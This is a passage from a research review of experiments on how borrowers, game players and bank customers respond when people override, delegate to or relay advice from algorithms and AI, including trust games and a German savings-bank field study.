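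When the researchers controlled for borrowers' guesses about what the investor expected, the differences in repayment between the groups almost disappeared. This would happen if the guesses caused the differences, but also if borrowers' repayment decisions shaped their guesses. Borrowers chose their repayment before making their guesses, so a person who had just decided to keep most of the money had a reason to report that the investor expected little, and the reward for a close guess was only 20 cents.

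Some smaller comparisons support the two steps. Among reciprocal borrowers, a private bad score lowered the guesses of those with low self-esteem by 5.56 units and of those with high self-esteem by 1.53, which fits earlier research finding that less confident people are easier to anchor. Learning of the override also lowered the guesses of the low-self-esteem group more. Bauer and Gill argue that people with low self-esteem especially want to avoid disappointing others, so an excuse is more useful to them. I would treat these comparisons as hints, because they divide an already modest sample into small groups and because low self-esteem could make people more sensitive to a bad score for other reasons.

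### Reciprocal people whom the score misjudged

The fall in repayment came mainly from people who normally repay well. The researchers classed borrowers as reciprocal if they scored at or above the median on a survey question about returning favours. With no prediction, reciprocal borrowers repaid 13.73 units on average. When an investor overrode a bad score from the algorithm, they repaid 9.49, or 31% less. After adjustment, the score accounts for 2.38 units of the fall and the override for another 1.69, though the evidence for the override's effect is borderline in this smaller group (p = 0.06).

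Less reciprocal borrowers repaid only 9.41 units to begin with, and a bad score barely affected them, whether or not the investor had seen it. This fits the idea that borrowers were looking for an excuse, because someone who was going to keep the money anyway doesn't need one. But an undeserved good score raised less reciprocal borrowers' repayment to 12.46 units. Disclosing a correct prediction had no detectable effect on either type of borrower.

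The survey question is a rough guide to who is trustworthy. For control borrowers, it correctly predicted whether they would repay more than 10 units only 63% of the time, about as often as the algorithm did. Some of the people classed as misjudged must therefore have been poor payers, and some of those classed as correctly judged must have been good ones. Errors like these usually make the measured difference between two groups smaller, so the real difference may be larger.

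This reaction costs the lender less when the algorithm is accurate, because fewer borrowers are misjudged. Suppose a lender overrides 100 bad scores and every borrower finds out. If the algorithm was right about 80 of them, the other 20 are reciprocal people who each repay 4.24 units less than they would have, which costs the lender about 85 units. If it was right about only 50, the cost is 212 units. Both figures assume that correctly scored borrowers don't react. With an accurate algorithm, the lender loses money mainly because most of these borrowers were never going to repay enough, and the reaction to the override adds little to the loss.

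A lender with good judgment has more to lose from disclosure. Suppose she overrides a bad score only when she has correctly identified a reciprocal borrower. If her borrowers never hear about their scores, they repay 13.73 units and she makes 3.73 on each loan. If they learn of the score and the override, they repay 9.49 and she loses 0.51, which makes her correct choices look like mistakes. However, the borrowers in the experiment received no explanation for the override, and they might react quite differently if they knew the lender had seen something good in them.

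### When the bad prediction came from experts

The results changed when the overridden prediction came from people. For these predictions, Bauer and Gill asked 35 researchers in psychology, economics and information systems to judge 15 fictitious borrowers each, then trained a decision tree to imitate their judgments. They told borrowers that the prediction followed a rule that independent experts had set in advance. A computer therefore applied a rule in both cases, and the relative accuracy of the two methods didn't affect the results because every borrower chose a repayment for each possible prediction. The difference came from what borrowers believed about the prediction's source.

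A private bad prediction had much the same effect from either source. Borrowers repaid 10.45 units when it came from the algorithm and 10.74 when it came from the experts. But when the investor had seen the experts' bad prediction and invested anyway, borrowers repaid 12.03 units, which was 2.90 more than after an override of the algorithm (p < 0.01) and almost as much as with no prediction at all.

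It is less certain that overriding an expert raised repayment. Repayment rose by 1.29 units, from 10.74 to 12.03, but the two expert groups had roughly 107 borrowers each, and their repayments varied a lot, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence is stronger that overriding the experts did less harm than overriding the algorithm.

Bauer and Gill trace the difference to what borrowers thought investors believed. Borrowers rated the experts and the algorithm as about equally accurate, at 63% to 64%, but they thought investors would put the experts at 73.1% and the algorithm at 63.6%. This second-order algorithm aversion was mistaken, because investors expected 66% accuracy from the experts and 66.9% from the algorithm. Investors also followed both about equally often, although with 25 investors only a large difference would have shown up.

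The argument is that an investor who overrides a prediction they believe in takes a bigger risk for the borrower, so the override looks kinder and the borrower feels more obliged to repay. Two findings support this. After an override, borrowers repaid more if they thought the investor had considered the prediction accurate. Borrowers in the group where investors overrode experts also agreed most strongly that investing despite a bad prediction shows genuine trust that they should reward.

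Borrowers' guesses about what investors expected back fit these explanations less well. If borrowers believed that investors dismissed the algorithm, they should have guessed that an investor who overrode it still expected about the usual 12.56 units, but they guessed 5.79. If overriding the experts seemed riskier, they should have guessed a lower figure for investors who did that. They guessed 6.37, which is slightly higher, though the difference could be chance. By these guesses, investors expected to lose 4.21 units when they overrode the algorithm and 3.63 when they overrode the experts. Borrowers rewarded only those who overrode the experts, even though the expected losses were about the same.

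Borrowers may have been judging the investor's nerve rather than the expected loss, and contradicting a group of experts perhaps takes more nerve than contradicting a computer. Bauer and Gill also suggest that people may want to prove human critics wrong but not care about proving an algorithm wrong. But then borrowers should also have repaid more after a private bad prediction from experts, and they didn't. That explanation holds only if people want to prove the critics wrong in front of the investor.

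### Did borrowers see the override as trust?

Borrowers on average didn't think an investor who overrode a bad prediction was confident of being repaid, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the experts. If they had seen the override as showing more trust than investing without a warning, they should have repaid more. They should also have guessed that the investor expected more back, since trusting someone with money normally means expecting to get it back. After an override of the algorithm, both repayments and guesses fell. After an override of the experts, repayments rose, if anything, but the guesses still fell from 10.27 to 6.37. The guesses varied widely, though, and some borrowers may well have seen the override as trust.

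A borrower can also repay an investor who doesn't expect it. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2018) point out in *Guilt averse or reciprocal?* that theories of guilt and theories of reciprocity make opposite predictions about what happens when the investor expects less. A borrower who wants to avoid guilt would repay less, but one who wants to return kindness would repay more, because investing while expecting little back is generous.

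In every version of the game, borrowers who thought the investor expected less also repaid less. This fits guilt, though here too the causation may run the other way. When the investor overrode an expert, borrowers thought the investor expected about 6 units but gave back about 12, which fits reciprocity better. The two motives can coexist, and *Disclosure of Belief–Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2024) models borrowers as having some combination of them. Perhaps borrowers repay mainly out of guilt when the investor overrides an algorithm, and also out of gratitude when the investor overrides an expert. The experiment doesn't show why the motives would differ.

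Borrowers might also have honestly inferred that an investor who ignores a bad score doesn't care about money. Bauer and Gill reply that the clearest sign of not caring would be ignoring a score the investor believed was accurate, so borrowers who thought the investor believed the score should have repaid less, but they repaid more. The difference between the two types of borrower also counts against this honest inference, because both had the same information about the investor, yet bad scores lowered the guesses of reciprocal borrowers much more. Self-serving interpretation therefore seems the better explanation for the algorithm results, though reciprocal borrowers may also have started with higher guesses, which had more room to fall.

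If uncertainty about the investor's motive is the problem, an explanation might help. In *Intention-based reciprocity and signaling of intentions*, Toussaert (2017) varied how credibly players in a trust game could signal their trust, and found that noise in the signal made players more pessimistic about each other. Chan and Wolk studied a gift-exchange game in which part of a gift could disappear by chance, and found that recipients reciprocated more when they could see what the giver had meant to send. Bauer and Gill accordingly suggest telling people why a decision-maker overrode their score. Investors in their own study couldn't give a reason, and they also couldn't signal extra confidence by sending more, because they had to send everything or nothing.

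### Do people resist predictions about themselves?

A person who receives a bad score might defy it out of "reactance", psychologists' term for the urge to reassert one's freedom when something threatens it. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, looked for reactance in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Nobody has trusted the giver with anything, so the game tests how people react to a prediction when there is no override to be grateful for.

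Each of the 754 participants had £2 to divide. An AI tool used their age, income, religiosity and other personal details to predict whether they would give at most a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Participants who received no prediction gave 35.8% on average, and those who saw theirs gave 31.5%. Seeing a prediction didn't make participants as a whole significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range. But people who scored high on a reactance questionnaire moved about 4 percentage points further below it.

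So people resisted the prediction, if that is the right word, mostly by giving less. A person who resents a prediction that they will give between a quarter and a half could defy it just as well by giving more. Even among participants who stayed within their predicted range, those who saw a prediction gave 41.4%, while those who didn't gave 46.8%. Seeing the range may have shown people how little they could give and still be normal, but Gorny and colleagues detected no change in what participants thought others gave or considered appropriate.

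In another version, a person who had tried out the AI tool decided whether participants would see its prediction. When this person approved the tool, participants gave about as much as those who received a prediction directly. When the person rejected it as unhelpful and withheld the prediction, participants gave about 29%. Gorny and colleagues interpret this as punishment for an unkind act, but the stranger who lost the money had no part in the decision. This is thin evidence about how people respond when someone overrules an AI, because all the rejections came from a single reviewer and the difference in the amount given after approval and rejection was not statistically reliable.

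Bauer and Gill's borrowers repaid less after a bad score and more after a good one, even when nobody else knew their score. They showed little sign of defying the score, so reactance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in repayment after an override.

People may go along with a prediction without seeing it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered participants a guaranteed dollar in one box and either three dollars or nothing in another. They could take both boxes or only the uncertain one. Participants learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the second box held money only if the AI had predicted they would leave the dollar. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Even so, 41% left the dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the second box's contents.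 The choice is a version of Newcomb's paradox (Nozick, 1969), and leaving the dollar can be rational for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. In hypothetical scenarios about jobs and phone deals, a human expert's predictions had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's.

When participants played five rounds against an AI that always made the same prediction, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado describe as self-fulfilling. The increase came from the group that the AI always predicted would take both boxes. In that group the second box was always empty, so anyone who left the dollar behind earned nothing that round. This gave them a good reason to start taking both boxes, whether or not they felt bound by the prediction. Bauer and Gill's result is stronger evidence of a self-fulfilling effect, because their borrowers had no such feedback.

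### Small stakes and the lack of a field test

The override lowered repayment by 1.32 units, or 13 cents. When more money is at stake, people may look for excuses less readily, or more readily because an excuse would let them keep more. Each investor was matched with roughly 23 borrowers, but the researchers paid the investor according to only one borrower's choice. This was true in every version, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it makes the situation less like owing money to a particular person.

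The pilot investors overrode bad predictions in only 15.4% of cases, a handful of decisions by 25 people. Most borrowers were therefore saying what they would do in a situation that never arose for them. The rate is also too imprecise to show how often investors in general would override a bad score.

Unlike real borrowers, players in the one-round game had no contract, reputation or later loan to protect. In *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, Liao, Martin and colleagues (2019) found in field experiments that warning borrowers about credit reporting reduced defaults by a similar amount whether the warning came before or after they took the loan. A borrower with a bad score can improve it by repaying, and that incentive might well outweigh any excuse an override provides. Bauer and Gill expect the effect to appear in real life where people have some freedom to do less,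 as when a borrower pays late or an employee does only what the contract requires.

Some field evidence suggests that a lender's expectations affect repayment. In *Prosocial Compliance in P2P Lending*, text messages conveying lenders' positive expectations made borrowers on a lending website considerably more likely to repay, while messages about the consequences of default had no lasting effect. A lender who overrides a bad score could send such a positive message at almost no cost, and it would contradict the borrower's convenient belief that the lender doesn't expect the money back. Nobody seems to have tried this with borrowers who know their scores.

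Evidence on work effort is less direct. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that tackles food insecurity. Volunteers who weren't strongly committed to the cause put in 11–14% less effort when an AI rather than a person evaluated their work, while the strongly committed worked just as hard. In Bauer and Gill's game, the more reciprocal people cut back. The two results are compatible because the volunteers were reacting to who judged them, not to a manager's override, but they make it hard to guess which employees would respond to an override.

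No other team appears to have repeated Bauer and Gill's experiment, and no field study appears to have measured repayment or work effort after people learned of an override in their favour. A company that hires some people against a test's advice could run such a study by telling a random half of them about the score and the manager's decision, then comparing the two halves' effort over the following months.

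## Games in which an algorithm decides in a person's place

Every investor in Bauer and Gill's game made the investment decision themselves, with or without a score. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether borrowers repay a person more than they would repay a machine. If they do, an override may have an advantage that the experiment didn't measure, because a borrower who gets a loan against an algorithm's advice can be sure that a person made the decision. The algorithm would have refused.

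Several teams have found that in trust games and similar games, people mostly give less back to machine partners than to human ones. The reason matters for overrides, because in many of these games it is unclear whether anybody would receive the money a participant returned.

### Keeping what a machine hands over

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had 403 people play a trust game with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The first player could end the game, which gave each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player either shared, so that each got 70, or took 100 and left the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Of the second players, 75% shared when a person had let them decide, compared with 34% when an AI agent had.

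Among second players, 83% predicted that an AI agent would cooperate and 79% predicted that a person would. First players also trusted both kinds of partner about equally often. Players treated AI agents and people differently only when they could profit from a partner's cooperation, which is why Karpus and colleagues call the difference exploitation rather than distrust.

Trusting someone in this game can be selfish, since 70 points beat 30. The researchers therefore designed another game in which the partner's move could only be kind. A participant passed the decision to a partner, who couldn't gain by passing it back and might end up with nothing. If the partner passed it back, the participant chose between a dollar each and two dollars for themselves. Among participants with a human partner, 43% shared, compared with 22% of those with an AI agent. Each group had only about 50 people,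 so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants who took the two dollars felt much less guilty if their partner was a machine.

That fits the theory that guilt comes from disappointing someone's expectations, because a machine presumably has none. But guilt toward machines may vary by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan showed no such tendency to exploit the agents. According to a university news item, LMU's *Philosophy*, the researchers suggest this is because Westerners feel guilty only about exploiting a person, whereas people in Japan feel just as guilty about exploiting a well-meaning robot.

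*In bot we trust?* (2023), a study by researchers at the London School of Economics, repeated the trust game with 539 people and the same payoffs. Second players shared with a human partner 58% of the time and with a bot 42% of the time. This gap of 16 percentage points is well under half the size of the original one, but it is still large enough to affect whether the first player gains by trusting. A first player who gives up a safe 30 points for a chance of 70 needs the second player to share about 43% of the time to break even. Trusting therefore earned human first players about 41 points on average and bots about 29, slightly less than the bots would have had by ending the game.

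People who scored higher on a scale of honesty and humility shared more often, but they favoured humans over bots about as much as everyone else. Attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on this preference either. In Bauer and Gill's game, by contrast, the more reciprocal borrowers were the ones who cut their repayments after an override. The preference for human partners seems to be more widespread than the reaction to an override, and may well have a different cause.

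One possible explanation is that people saw nobody to repay. The London researchers didn't tell participants whether the bot's winnings went to anyone, and they cite a review in which 132 of 160 studies of games with machines gave no such information. A second player who keeps 100 points may reasonably believe that no one has lost anything. Karpus and colleagues also ran versions in which the AI agent earned money for an institution, and people still exploited the agent. Those versions are fairly close to the case of a bank's lending algorithm, though the researchers point out that an institution is not the same as a particular person who doesn't get the money.

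The presence of another person may also affect how people treat an algorithm. In *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023), 101 people took turns trusting an opponent and being trusted, over two sets of 64 rounds. The opponent was always a computer program, but some participants believed they were playing the experimenter. Participants who knew they faced an algorithm honoured trust 20% of the time, compared with 34% for those who believed they faced a person, a difference that could be due to chance. But as the game went on, willingness to honour trust fell faster among those who knew they faced an algorithm. Their decline was slower if they had met the experimenter on a video call and knew she was still online, even though she took no part in the game.

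So having a person present might make people more cooperative even when that person decides nothing. However, participants on the call may have cooperated more only because they felt watched, and the points weren't worth any money.

### When ChatGPT plays for someone else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for another participant. That participant received the resulting payoff just as if they had made the choice, which removed the doubt about who gets the money. The 2,905 players, recruited online in Britain, each played five games in every role. They learned what others had done only at the end, so they were reacting to what they imagined ChatGPT would do rather than to its actual decisions.

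In the trust game, both players started with 5 units. The sender could give up 2, which became 6 for the other player, who could then return any amount from 0 to 6. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating if they expect the other to cooperate. The coordination game paid more if both players picked the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to divide 10 units, and the other could reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

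Where players knew who had decided, the averages were as follows.

| Player's decision | Partner decides personally | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts the partner with 2 units | 74% | 62% |
| Returns to a partner who trusted them | 2.55 units | 2.35 units |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
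| Offers in the ultimatum game | 4.81 units | 4.53 units |
| Lowest offer they would accept | 4.12 units | 4.17 units |

All of these differences are statistically reliable, although the last is tiny. In the second row, the one that bears on reciprocity, players returned 8% less when ChatGPT had made the trusting move. Since the sender gave up 2 units, the profit from trusting fell by more than a third, from 0.55 to 0.35.

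That is still a much smaller drop than in the experiment by Falk and colleagues, where people gave back about a fifth as much when dice had chosen the gift. The two experiments differ in many ways, but players evidently didn't treat ChatGPT's move as pure chance. Perhaps they were responding to the result, which was the same whoever had made the decision. A trusting move left the sender with 3 units and the other player with 11.

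The players also trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted people, which Karpus and colleagues had not found with their AI agents. One possible reason is that each of Dvorak's players answered for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which invites comparison, while each of Karpus's participants faced only one kind of partner. The players' caution was partly justified, because ChatGPT returned little in the trust game, although it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

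For overrides, it matters whether people mind that a machine decided or that their partner chose to let it. In one version of the games studied by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT took over at random half of the time, and in another the partner chose whether to delegate the decision. The researchers combined all the players' decisions into an index of how much those decisions added to the players' payoffs. In the random version, the index was 0.65 for decisions towards ChatGPT and 0.69 for decisions towards a person. When the partner could choose, it was 0.63 if the partner had delegated and 0.71 if the partner had kept the decision. The gap was about twice as wide when the partner could choose, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this difference is not due to chance.

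The partner who could have delegated but didn't is the experiment's closest equivalent to someone who overrides an algorithm. Players may have rewarded that partner slightly for not delegating, but the evidence is weak because the rise from 0.69 to 0.71 is small and comes from comparing different groups. In a test planned in advance, the researchers also found no significant difference in how generously players treated ChatGPT after a random takeover and after deliberate delegation.

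The lower returns may not reflect weaker gratitude. When ChatGPT took over at random, the researchers' measure of reciprocity hardly changed (0.62 against 0.63). But players said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person. Dvorak and colleagues use this to explain the lower returns, but it is an odd reason, since a real person ended up with less money either way.

Players could also answer seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and have ChatGPT decide based on their answers. Personalisation didn't restore any of the lost cooperation. It may have been too weak a test of whether people want decisions to reflect their partner's own values, because most players doubted that the personalised version represented anyone properly.

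### Secret delegation

None of these reactions appeared when players couldn't tell whether their partner or ChatGPT had decided. In a third version, partners could delegate in secret and did so 41% of the time, compared with 38% when delegation was open. Players expected others to delegate, yet they behaved as if they were dealing with a person. The payoff index was 0.71, whereas it would have been about 0.68 if players had mixed their usual treatment of people and of ChatGPT in proportion to how often partners delegated.

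Players could have told themselves that a machine had probably made the decision and kept more of the money, but they didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that people use any uncertainty as an excuse. Borrowers in Bauer and Gill's game did seem to use their uncertainty that way, perhaps because they knew a person had decided and were unsure only about that person's motives. People may find it easier to believe that someone had bad motives than that no person made the decision.

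Disclosure therefore disadvantages people who delegate and benefits those who decide for themselves, provided others can tell that they did. In a separate test, 647 raters mostly couldn't distinguish ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. ChatGPT's written reasons were more technical and focused on expected payoffs, so once raters also saw the reasons, they did better than chance in every game except the coordination game. The study used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. At that time, a short explanation from a loan officer might have worked as proof that a human was involved, but newer models can write much more natural explanations.

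### Lenders who leave the decision to someone else

In Dvorak's experiment, a partner who gave up a decision always gave it to a machine. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), a paper from the Dutch research network Netspar, separates the effects of delegation and automation with a modified trust game. A lender either decides personally whether to lend or leaves the decision to another person or an algorithm. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated. The drop was larger when the lender had delegated to an algorithm than to a person, even though the researchers kept the financial incentives and what the players could observe the same.

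Borrowers also repaid less after delegation to a human agent, so some of the loss is not due to the use of a machine. A bank that replaced its algorithm with an outside contractor would recover only part of the loss. The comparison also suggests that earlier experiments mixed two effects, because when an AI agent plays alone, the participant is both dealing with a machine and not being trusted by any person.

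Borrowers said they repaid less because the lender had put in little effort and wasn't involved. This differs in part from the usual account of kindness, which is based on what the other person gave up or risked, because a lender who delegates can lose as much money as one who decides alone. Borrowers cared about the lender's time and attention, which the lender has to give up but which don't change anyone's payoff. On this view, a loan officer who reads an application for half an hour earns some goodwill that an officer who approves it in ten seconds doesn't, even if both lend the same amount on the same terms.

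It is plausible that borrowers kept the money because the lender had made no effort, but they would also rather give that explanation than admit to wanting the money. Researchers could test the explanation by varying the lender's effort directly. They could have some lenders spend ten minutes on a borrower's file before handing the decision to the algorithm, tell the borrowers about it, and see whether repayment recovered.

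Lenders in the experiment were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, even though borrowers punished that choice more. More than half of the time, Dvorak's players also delegated the decision about whether to trust someone, even when the other player would find out. They may not have foreseen the other player's reaction, or they may have thought it was worth it to avoid writing a justification. They delegated slightly more often when the other player would not find out, which suggests that at least a few of them expected the reaction.

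### Adding an override to these games

These experiments compare decisions by people with decisions by machines. None of them includes an override, so applying their results to overrides requires two further assumptions.

An override may show the recipient that a person was involved. A loan officer who agrees with an algorithm may have studied the case just as carefully, but the recipient can't tell this from the decision. In Bauer and Gill's game, whether an investor knew of a good score made no detectable difference to repayment, so borrowers apparently didn't assume that an investor who followed advice was uninvolved. An override should have the most effect where recipients would otherwise assume that the process was automatic, as with a small online loan.

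The other assumption is that people react to a personal decision in the same way whether or not it comes with a bad score. The delegation games can't test this, because nobody in them received a prediction about themselves.

A few experiments come closer. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants set prices for competing firms. Some could hand pricing to an algorithm at the start of each series of rounds, while others received its recommendations and could override them. Participants relied on the algorithm more when they could override it. If lenders behave the same way, a right to override could mean that algorithms decide more loans, and those borrowers might feel less obliged to repay. But pricing games have no recipient who can return a favour. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) uses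 a design in which one participant entrusts a risky investment to an agent, who can decide alone or rely on an algorithm and can then be rewarded or penalised in response. However, an agent who decides alone hasn't necessarily rejected a specific recommendation from the algorithm.

Combining the two kinds of experiment would mostly require adding one group of borrowers. Suppose all the borrowers have a bad score, know it, and get the loan anyway. In the first group, the algorithm rejects the loan and a random draw reverses the rejection. In the second, a lender who hasn't seen the score makes the loan. In the third, the lender has seen the score and lends despite it. Comparing the first two groups would show how much a personal decision matters to someone with a bad score. The effect of the override, which Bauer and Gill measured, would be the difference between the second and third groups.

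In their game, that second difference was negative, as repayment fell from 10.45 to 9.13 units. This doesn't contradict the delegation studies. If borrowers returned, say, 8 units after a random draw, a personal decision by an uninformed lender would raise repayment by 2.45 units. Overriding the algorithm would reduce that gain by 1.32 units, so the lender would still receive more than if a machine had decided. If borrowers returned 10 units after the draw, the override would lower repayment by more than a personal decision raised it. No one has run the random-draw group needed to distinguish these cases.

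Such an experiment should also vary how much work the lender visibly does. Some lenders who override the score could read the borrower's questionnaire answers and write a sentence about why they disagreed with it, while others only press a button. Half of the borrowers should say what they think the lender expects before they choose a repayment, not after.

The lender's effort may explain both sets of results. Borrowers in the Netspar game complained that an absent lender hadn't bothered with them, and Bauer and Gill's borrowers may have concluded something similar about an investor who ignored a bad score. If so, a lender who overrides the score by pressing a button should get less back than one who never saw it, and a lender who has clearly studied the case should get more. If both get less, the cause is the bad score or the excuse it offers, and more effort by the lender won't help.

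The sizes of these effects would still be hard to generalise to a bank. Irlenbusch's (2026) survey of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI*, treats laboratory and online games as good evidence about why people respond as they do, but often uncertain evidence about behaviour elsewhere. For example, an online lender who spends ten minutes on a stranger's file has done something unusual, whereas a bank's customers may expect that much effort and notice only when it is missing.

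## Bank customers whose adviser can change the AI's advice

The trust games used small sums and anonymous partners, whereas *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks. Some customers received investment advice from an AI, and others from a banker who had seen the AI's assessment and could depart from it. Nobody had scored these customers, so trust here means acting on advice rather than returning a favour.

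Customers followed the banker's advice more often than the AI's. But they never learned whether the banker had changed the AI's advice, so the experiment shows only how people respond to someone who can override an AI.

### Ten loans and three kinds of adviser

In 2021 the bank was considering offering its customers a new investment, personal loans to strangers. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a lending platform. It used seven facts, including the borrower's income, job and interest rate, to predict default, and was right about 73% of the time on new loans. The AI rated each loan's risk from 1 to 7 and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

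Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. They didn't see whether the AI recommended investing, and they earned money for correct recommendations. Seeing the rating brought their recommendations closer to the AI's, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's 30% of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

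Research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches that autumn, and the analysis covers 130 of them. Each customer had €100 for each of ten loans and could keep or invest it. Those who invested got the money back with interest if the borrower repaid and lost it if the borrower defaulted. Customers first decided without advice, then received advice and decided again. A lottery selected at least one in ten customers to be paid according to one of their decisions.

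One group received the AI's advice, another received the bankers' advice, and a third received the bankers' advice with no mention of AI. For each loan, the bankers' advice was the advice they had given most often, but customers were told that it came from a single bank manager.

Customers in the first two groups read that the AI was a deep neural network that had caught 70% of defaulting borrowers in a test. The second group also read that the manager always made the final recommendation and didn't have to follow the AI. They also learned that the manager's commission gave no reason to mislead them, while the AI group got no similar reassurance.

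### Who followed the advice

Yang and colleagues counted customers as following the advice if their final decision matched it. Both groups received identical advice on four of the ten loans. On those four, customers followed the banker 79% of the time and the AI 68%.

Before hearing any advice, the AI group had already made the recommended choice on 69% of these decisions, and the AI's advice did not raise that share overall. In the banker's group, the share rose from 66% to 79%.

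Across all ten loans, having a banker involved raised customers' agreement with the advice by 15.5 points (standard error 4.6), after adjusting for their first choices and other characteristics. The increase was 21.3 points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier than moderate. For the safer loans it was 9.4 points, which is compatible with no effect.

Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a human matters more under uncertainty, but the evidence for a difference between riskier and safer loans is weak. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the gap between 21.3 and 9.4 could be chance. Because the analysis gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, the comparison between the groups also comes almost entirely from only four loans, those with identical advice. The advice was not to invest in the two riskier ones, where both borrowers defaulted,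 and to invest in the two safer ones, where both repaid. So customers may simply have taken a banker's warnings more seriously than a machine's.

### What customers earned

Yang and colleagues report that the banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by 44.92%. They calculated this from the logarithm of the payoff plus one, so it isn't a 45% gain in euros. On that scale, keeping €100 scores about 4.6 and losing it all scores 0. The same effect would appear if the banker's involvement saved customers from a total loss in 8 out of 100 decisions, which would raise the average payoff by about €8, or roughly 7%.

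The entire gain came from the riskier loans, where following the advice meant keeping money out of loans that defaulted. Customers gained because they followed the advice more, and the advice happened to be right on all four loans that account for the difference.

The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans. The bankers changed the AI's recommendation on two. They advised against a loan at 20% interest that the AI had correctly recommended, and they recommended one at 16% that the AI had wrongly advised against. Because the 16% loan ran longer, the two changes together would have left a customer who followed them €37 better off.

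Based on the published loan terms, a customer who followed the AI on every loan would have ended with about €107 per loan, and one who followed the bankers with about €111. Investing in all ten loans would have paid more, about €112 per loan, mainly because both advisers warned against the most profitable one. Customers' average payoff across all three groups fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it, although their results became less variable.

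### Reassurance or better advice

Customers who weren't told about the AI followed the same advice at least as often as customers who knew the banker used one. So the customers who knew weren't following the banker because they expected two advisers to be more accurate than one.

Yang and colleagues propose that a human adviser makes people more comfortable with a decision. They draw on a theory of persuasion that distinguishes the content of a message from cues such as who delivers it. According to the theory, people rely more on these cues when a decision is hard. In HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), co-author Xitong Li says that people in uncertain situations value emotional assurance that AI alone can't offer.

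To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment online in 2024 with 100 German speakers and analysed the responses of 87. Everyone saw the bankers' version of the advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Half believed it came from an AI, and half from a banker with access to one. The description no longer mentioned the banker's commission. Participants followed the banker 71% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. The adjusted gap was 7.1 points (standard error 3.0), about half the gap at the bank. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, but the assurance about commission may also have accounted for part of the gap at the bank.

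Beforehand, participants expected a banker with an AI to be right 76% of the time, an AI alone 69%, and a banker alone 65%. But these expectations didn't predict who followed the advice, and controlling for them didn't change the gap.

The evidence that emotional comfort explains the gap is suggestive. Participants who felt more comfortable and content relying on their adviser followed the advice more, and those unsure of their own choices felt this more with the banker. But accounting for this feeling reduced the gap only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, leaving most of it unexplained. Participants also rated their feelings after making their decisions, so having followed the advice may have led them to report more comfort with it.

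The bank's customers made their choices a year before ChatGPT appeared, and a professional's name may matter less now. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 American adults rated financial advice that varied in writing style and labelled source (an AI, a certified planner or an online community). The planner label made the source seem more knowledgeable but had few other consistent effects, and style mattered more. Three-quarters of the participants used AI regularly or frequently. But they judged hypothetical cases, so the study is weak evidence against an effect that Yang and colleagues still found in 2024 with money at stake.

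### The power to override and its use

The bank's customers knew that the banker could overrule the AI, but they saw only the final recommendation, so they couldn't tell that the bankers and the AI disagreed on two of the loans. The estimated effect comes mainly from loans on which the bankers and the AI agreed, so the banker didn't need to change the AI's advice to gain customers' trust.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the power to override from the effect of a person's presence. That would require another group whose banker passes on and explains the AI's advice but can't change it. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) comes close to that case, using records from a large American investment service. An algorithm managed the portfolios, while human advisers explained the plan and supported the clients. The firm assigned advisers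 by workload, which made the assignment nearly random.

How likely clients were to stay with the service depended on which adviser they had, especially after poor returns, though their portfolios and returns didn't differ significantly between advisers. The advisers who kept more clients met them more often in normal times, while the others became more active only after returns had fallen. An adviser can evidently affect trust in an automated service without changing its investment decisions. But Greig and colleagues compare better and worse advisers, so they can't say how much clients would have trusted the service with no adviser.

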